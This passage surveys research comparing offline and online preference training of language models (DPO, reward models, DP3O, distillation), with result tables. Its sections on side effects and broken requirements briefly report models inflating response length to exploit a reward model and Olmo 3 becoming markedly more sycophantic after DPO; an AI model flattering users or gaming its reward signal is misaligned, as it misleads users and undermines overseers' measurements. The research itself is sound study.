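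In chat, offline DPO averaged 42.3 per cent over both benchmarks and both judges, and online DPO averaged 64.1 per cent. Refreshing the sampling model every five updates preserved 90 per cent of the gain from online training. Refreshing it every ten updates preserved 87 per cent overall, but only 39 per cent on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. Refreshing it every 100 updates made chat training too unstable. Since 32 updates covered all 1,000 prompts, the sampling model would have been about three passes out of date by each refresh.

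Less frequent refreshes let a developer generate the responses for many updates in parallel, but they do not remove the side effects of training on samples. Chat responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. In mathematics, the model's choice of next token became much less varied in every run except the offline one, where the measurement could not have detected a change. Keeping the original reference policy also made mathematical answers more likely to suddenly become very short and less accurate. This is a practical argument against the fixed reference that the theoretical analysis of IPO supports.

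### Why samples without new judgements help

Swamy and colleagues explain that the online advantage is puzzling because sampling adds no information about what people want, a point Tang and colleagues also stressed. Fitting a reward model to the recorded comparisons cannot add any either, by the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory.

Offline DPO and RLHF provably reach the same policy under ideal conditions, no matter how few comparisons there are or how poorly they cover the possible responses. The main condition is that DPO's implied scores, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, can represent exactly the same functions as the reward model.

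In one experiment, Pythia models, a family of small open language models, were trained to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model was the same network as the policy with one extra layer, and was trained on the same human comparisons as offline DPO. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the top and bottom ones. The optimiser and its settings were the same as for offline DPO, so only the training data differed. Online DPO won more often than offline DPO with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

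According to Song and colleagues, offline DPO does worse because it cannot keep the policy close enough to the reference. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but point out that adding a KL penalty to DPO does not close the whole gap. They also considered whether redundant samples make the search easier, as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even when it already has a unique solution. However, nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely raised the win rate.

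Reward models might also make better use of varied data. One experiment tested this with a narrower dataset of the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the better one in each pair. Online DPO still improved a model that had finished offline DPO. But when it began from the starting model, it only roughly matched offline DPO, since both then learned from summaries by the same model. This suggests that fresh responses matter after all, because online training gained an advantage only once the policy had moved away from the model that wrote the offline data. The chat and mathematics experiments support this, since their offline responses also came from the starting model and later refreshes helped.

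The last explanation is that reward models judge unfamiliar responses better than DPO's implied scores do. The experiments confirmed this, both on held-out human comparisons and when each model chose the best of several new summaries. This does not explain why two nearly identical networks, trained on the same data, differ in this way.

### Judging as the simpler task

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging responses well is simpler to learn than writing good ones. In a maze, recognising a successful path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas finding one requires the right choice at every junction. Neural networks also tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. Fitting a reward model would then find a simple scoring rule, and reinforcement learning would search only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, while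 DPO has to search among all policies.

This explanation implies that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as generating. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and online DPO improved the win rate over offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. In the second, the true score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a summary written by a person. To judge a summary by that measure, a model has to know the human summary, and if it knew that, it could copy it. Online DPO did not improve the score, but an extra pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

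Neither test distinguishes this explanation from others. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better, and a theory based on coverage also implies a smaller online gain. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model is inaccurate because it has no access to the human summary of a new post. Online training with an inaccurate reward model should fail regardless of why online training usually works.

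Another result also supports the explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose among new summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. But the explanation also implies that the advantage of online training should eventually vanish with enough human comparisons. In the experiments, the advantage stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the dataset grew, possibly because even the full dataset was far too small.

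*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes one version of the argument, which holds that DPO's implied scores are worse because the model must learn to generate good answers to recognise them. The paper proves that an implied score can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the probability of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this bound is about 22,000, so a probability of $10^{-20}$ would remain negligible.

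They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. A one-billion-parameter model never generated a valid route, although its implied scores correctly identified the valid route in 99.3 per cent of test pairs. A separate reward model did so in 98.0 per cent.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of implied scores to their dependence on exact wording. Raising the implied score of one response may not raise the score of a paraphrase, and can even lower it. In experiments with six models, separate reward models were more reliable when responses had been paraphrased or translated, but implied scores did as well or better on mathematics and code. These results weaken the claim that generation makes judging harder to learn, but not the finding that a separate reward model often judges better. That finding is also consistent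 with results from offline constrained methods, where MoCAN, which uses separate score models, did slightly better than PeCAN, which uses DPO's implied scores.

### Distilling the reward model into DPO

If much of the online advantage comes from the reward model, an offline method may be able to obtain some of it without sampling. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, propose such a method, called DP3O. It first fits a reward model to the recorded pairs and calculates the probability $\hat p$ that this model gives to the human choice in each pair. It then trains the policy on the same pairs with the loss

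$$-\mathbb{E}\big[t\log p_\theta+(1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)\big],\qquad t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability of the human choice under DPO's implied scores, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. At $\alpha=1$, this is ordinary DPO.

Suppose $\alpha=0.5$ and the reward model gives the human choice a probability of 0.7. The target $t$ is then 0.85, and the loss is lowest when the implied scores differ by $\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx1.73$. Unlike DPO with one label per pair, DP3O therefore gives each pair a specific score difference to reach, which depends on how clear the preference seems. DP3O is offline in both senses.

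Zhang and colleagues tested DP3O with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on prompts from HH-RLHF. In place of human raters, a larger reward model labelled the training pairs and later evaluated the results, so the true scores were known. The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the starting model's responses and one against the preferred responses in the dataset. In two of the settings, the researchers deliberately reversed some labels.

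| Method | Original labels (%) | 30% reversed (%) | 45% reversed (%) | Training time with original labels (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| d-DPO, which copies the reward model's scores | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

With the original labels, DP3O closed only about half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, although the paper describes DP3O's performance as comparable to that of iterative DPO. DP3O took 42 per cent less time than iterative DPO. The rest of the gap is probably due to iterative DPO's use of new samples, but iterative DPO also chose its pairs from eight responses to each prompt, which gave it clearer contrasts between preferred and rejected responses.

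The order changed when 45 per cent of the labels were reversed. Iterative DPO became worse with each round, falling from 19.3 to 12.8 and then 11.3 per cent. Each round trained the policy on rankings from an inaccurate reward model, so the reward model's errors accumulated. A developer with poor labels may therefore do better with no new samples than with samples ranked by a bad reward model.

Two further tests support the view that the separate reward model matters. In the first, DP3O did worse when its probabilities came from a DPO model's implied scores. In the second, the researchers trained both kinds of model on randomly reversed labels. The model with implied scores memorised the labels completely, while the separate reward model stayed at chance. This suggests that a separate reward model is less able to fit noise, even with the same underlying network.

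The advantage was smaller with larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B had a length-controlled win rate of 17.6 per cent with DP3O, 16.6 with d-DPO and 15.1 with DPO. Llama-3-8B scored 19.3 with DP3O and 18.2 with DPO.

### What recent open models use

Recent open models combine offline and online stages. The Allen Institute for AI first fine-tuned its open model Olmo 3 on example answers, then applied DPO, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an unusual method for making the DPO pairs, called delta learning. The preferred response comes from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model, on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better. Further training Olmo 3 to imitate the strong model's answers alone made it worse, but the same answers were useful when paired with inferior ones.

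*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this stage included 125,000 delta-learning pairs, with responses from models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and another 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. The delta-learning pairs are offline in both senses, but they do not record human judgements. A guarantee about what people prefer would need additional evidence that people would choose the stronger model's answers.

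DeepSeek relies more on online training. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained separate specialist models, each with fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then used on-policy distillation in place of the reinforcement-learning stage that had mixed tasks for its previous model. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained generates responses and learns to match a teacher model's token probabilities on them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. DeepSeek also kept training a component that speeds up text generation, partly to make sampling faster during training.

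DPO, GRPO and on-policy distillation all train a model towards an objective, without setting a limit on behaviour that the finished model must meet or producing a certificate. DeepSeek-V4's training illustrates the difference between an objective and a limit. Each of its three reasoning modes had its own length penalty, which is a fixed multiplier, and its own context window, which is a hard limit on length.

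### Higher win rates and broken requirements

Most of these comparisons report win rates or accuracy, which do not show whether a model meets a separate requirement. Lanchantin and colleagues measured both chat and mathematics after training on either task or both, so their data illustrate the problem. For example, a developer might require that training not reduce accuracy on Math500 below its original 47.4 per cent.

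| Online DPO on | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Math500 (%) | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 62.8 | 35.0 | No |
| Mathematics only | 36.2 | 58.7 | Yes |
| Both together | 65.6 | 57.3 | Yes |
| Chat, then mathematics | 71.9 | 54.7 | Yes |
| Mathematics, then chat | 78.8 | 33.3 | No |

Of the five models, the one with the highest win rate misses the requirement by 14 points. The best model that meets it has a win rate 6.9 points lower. All five used online training, so fresh samples did not prevent the violation. The reward model for chat did not account for mathematical accuracy, and training on its scores lowered that accuracy.

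DP3O shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. It raised Mistral-7B's average over six benchmarks from 57.3 to 60.2 per cent, but lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 28.1 to 23.5. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model agrees with users to please them, more than doubled in Olmo 3's seven-billion-parameter model after DPO. The later reinforcement learning did not undo the increase.

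To test directly whether feasibility methods keep a model within a set limit, researchers would give offline, semi-online and online training the same human judgements and the same limit. People would then label new responses from each finished model, and the researchers would report how often each method exceeded the limit and how often it returned no model. In the closest existing comparison, multi-shot training met its required safety gains more often than one-shot training, but a learned safety model rather than people measured those gains. Testing reliability also takes many more training runs than comparing win rates. Researchers would need at least 59 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a method exceeds its limit in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, whereas Swamy and colleagues based their comparisons on three.
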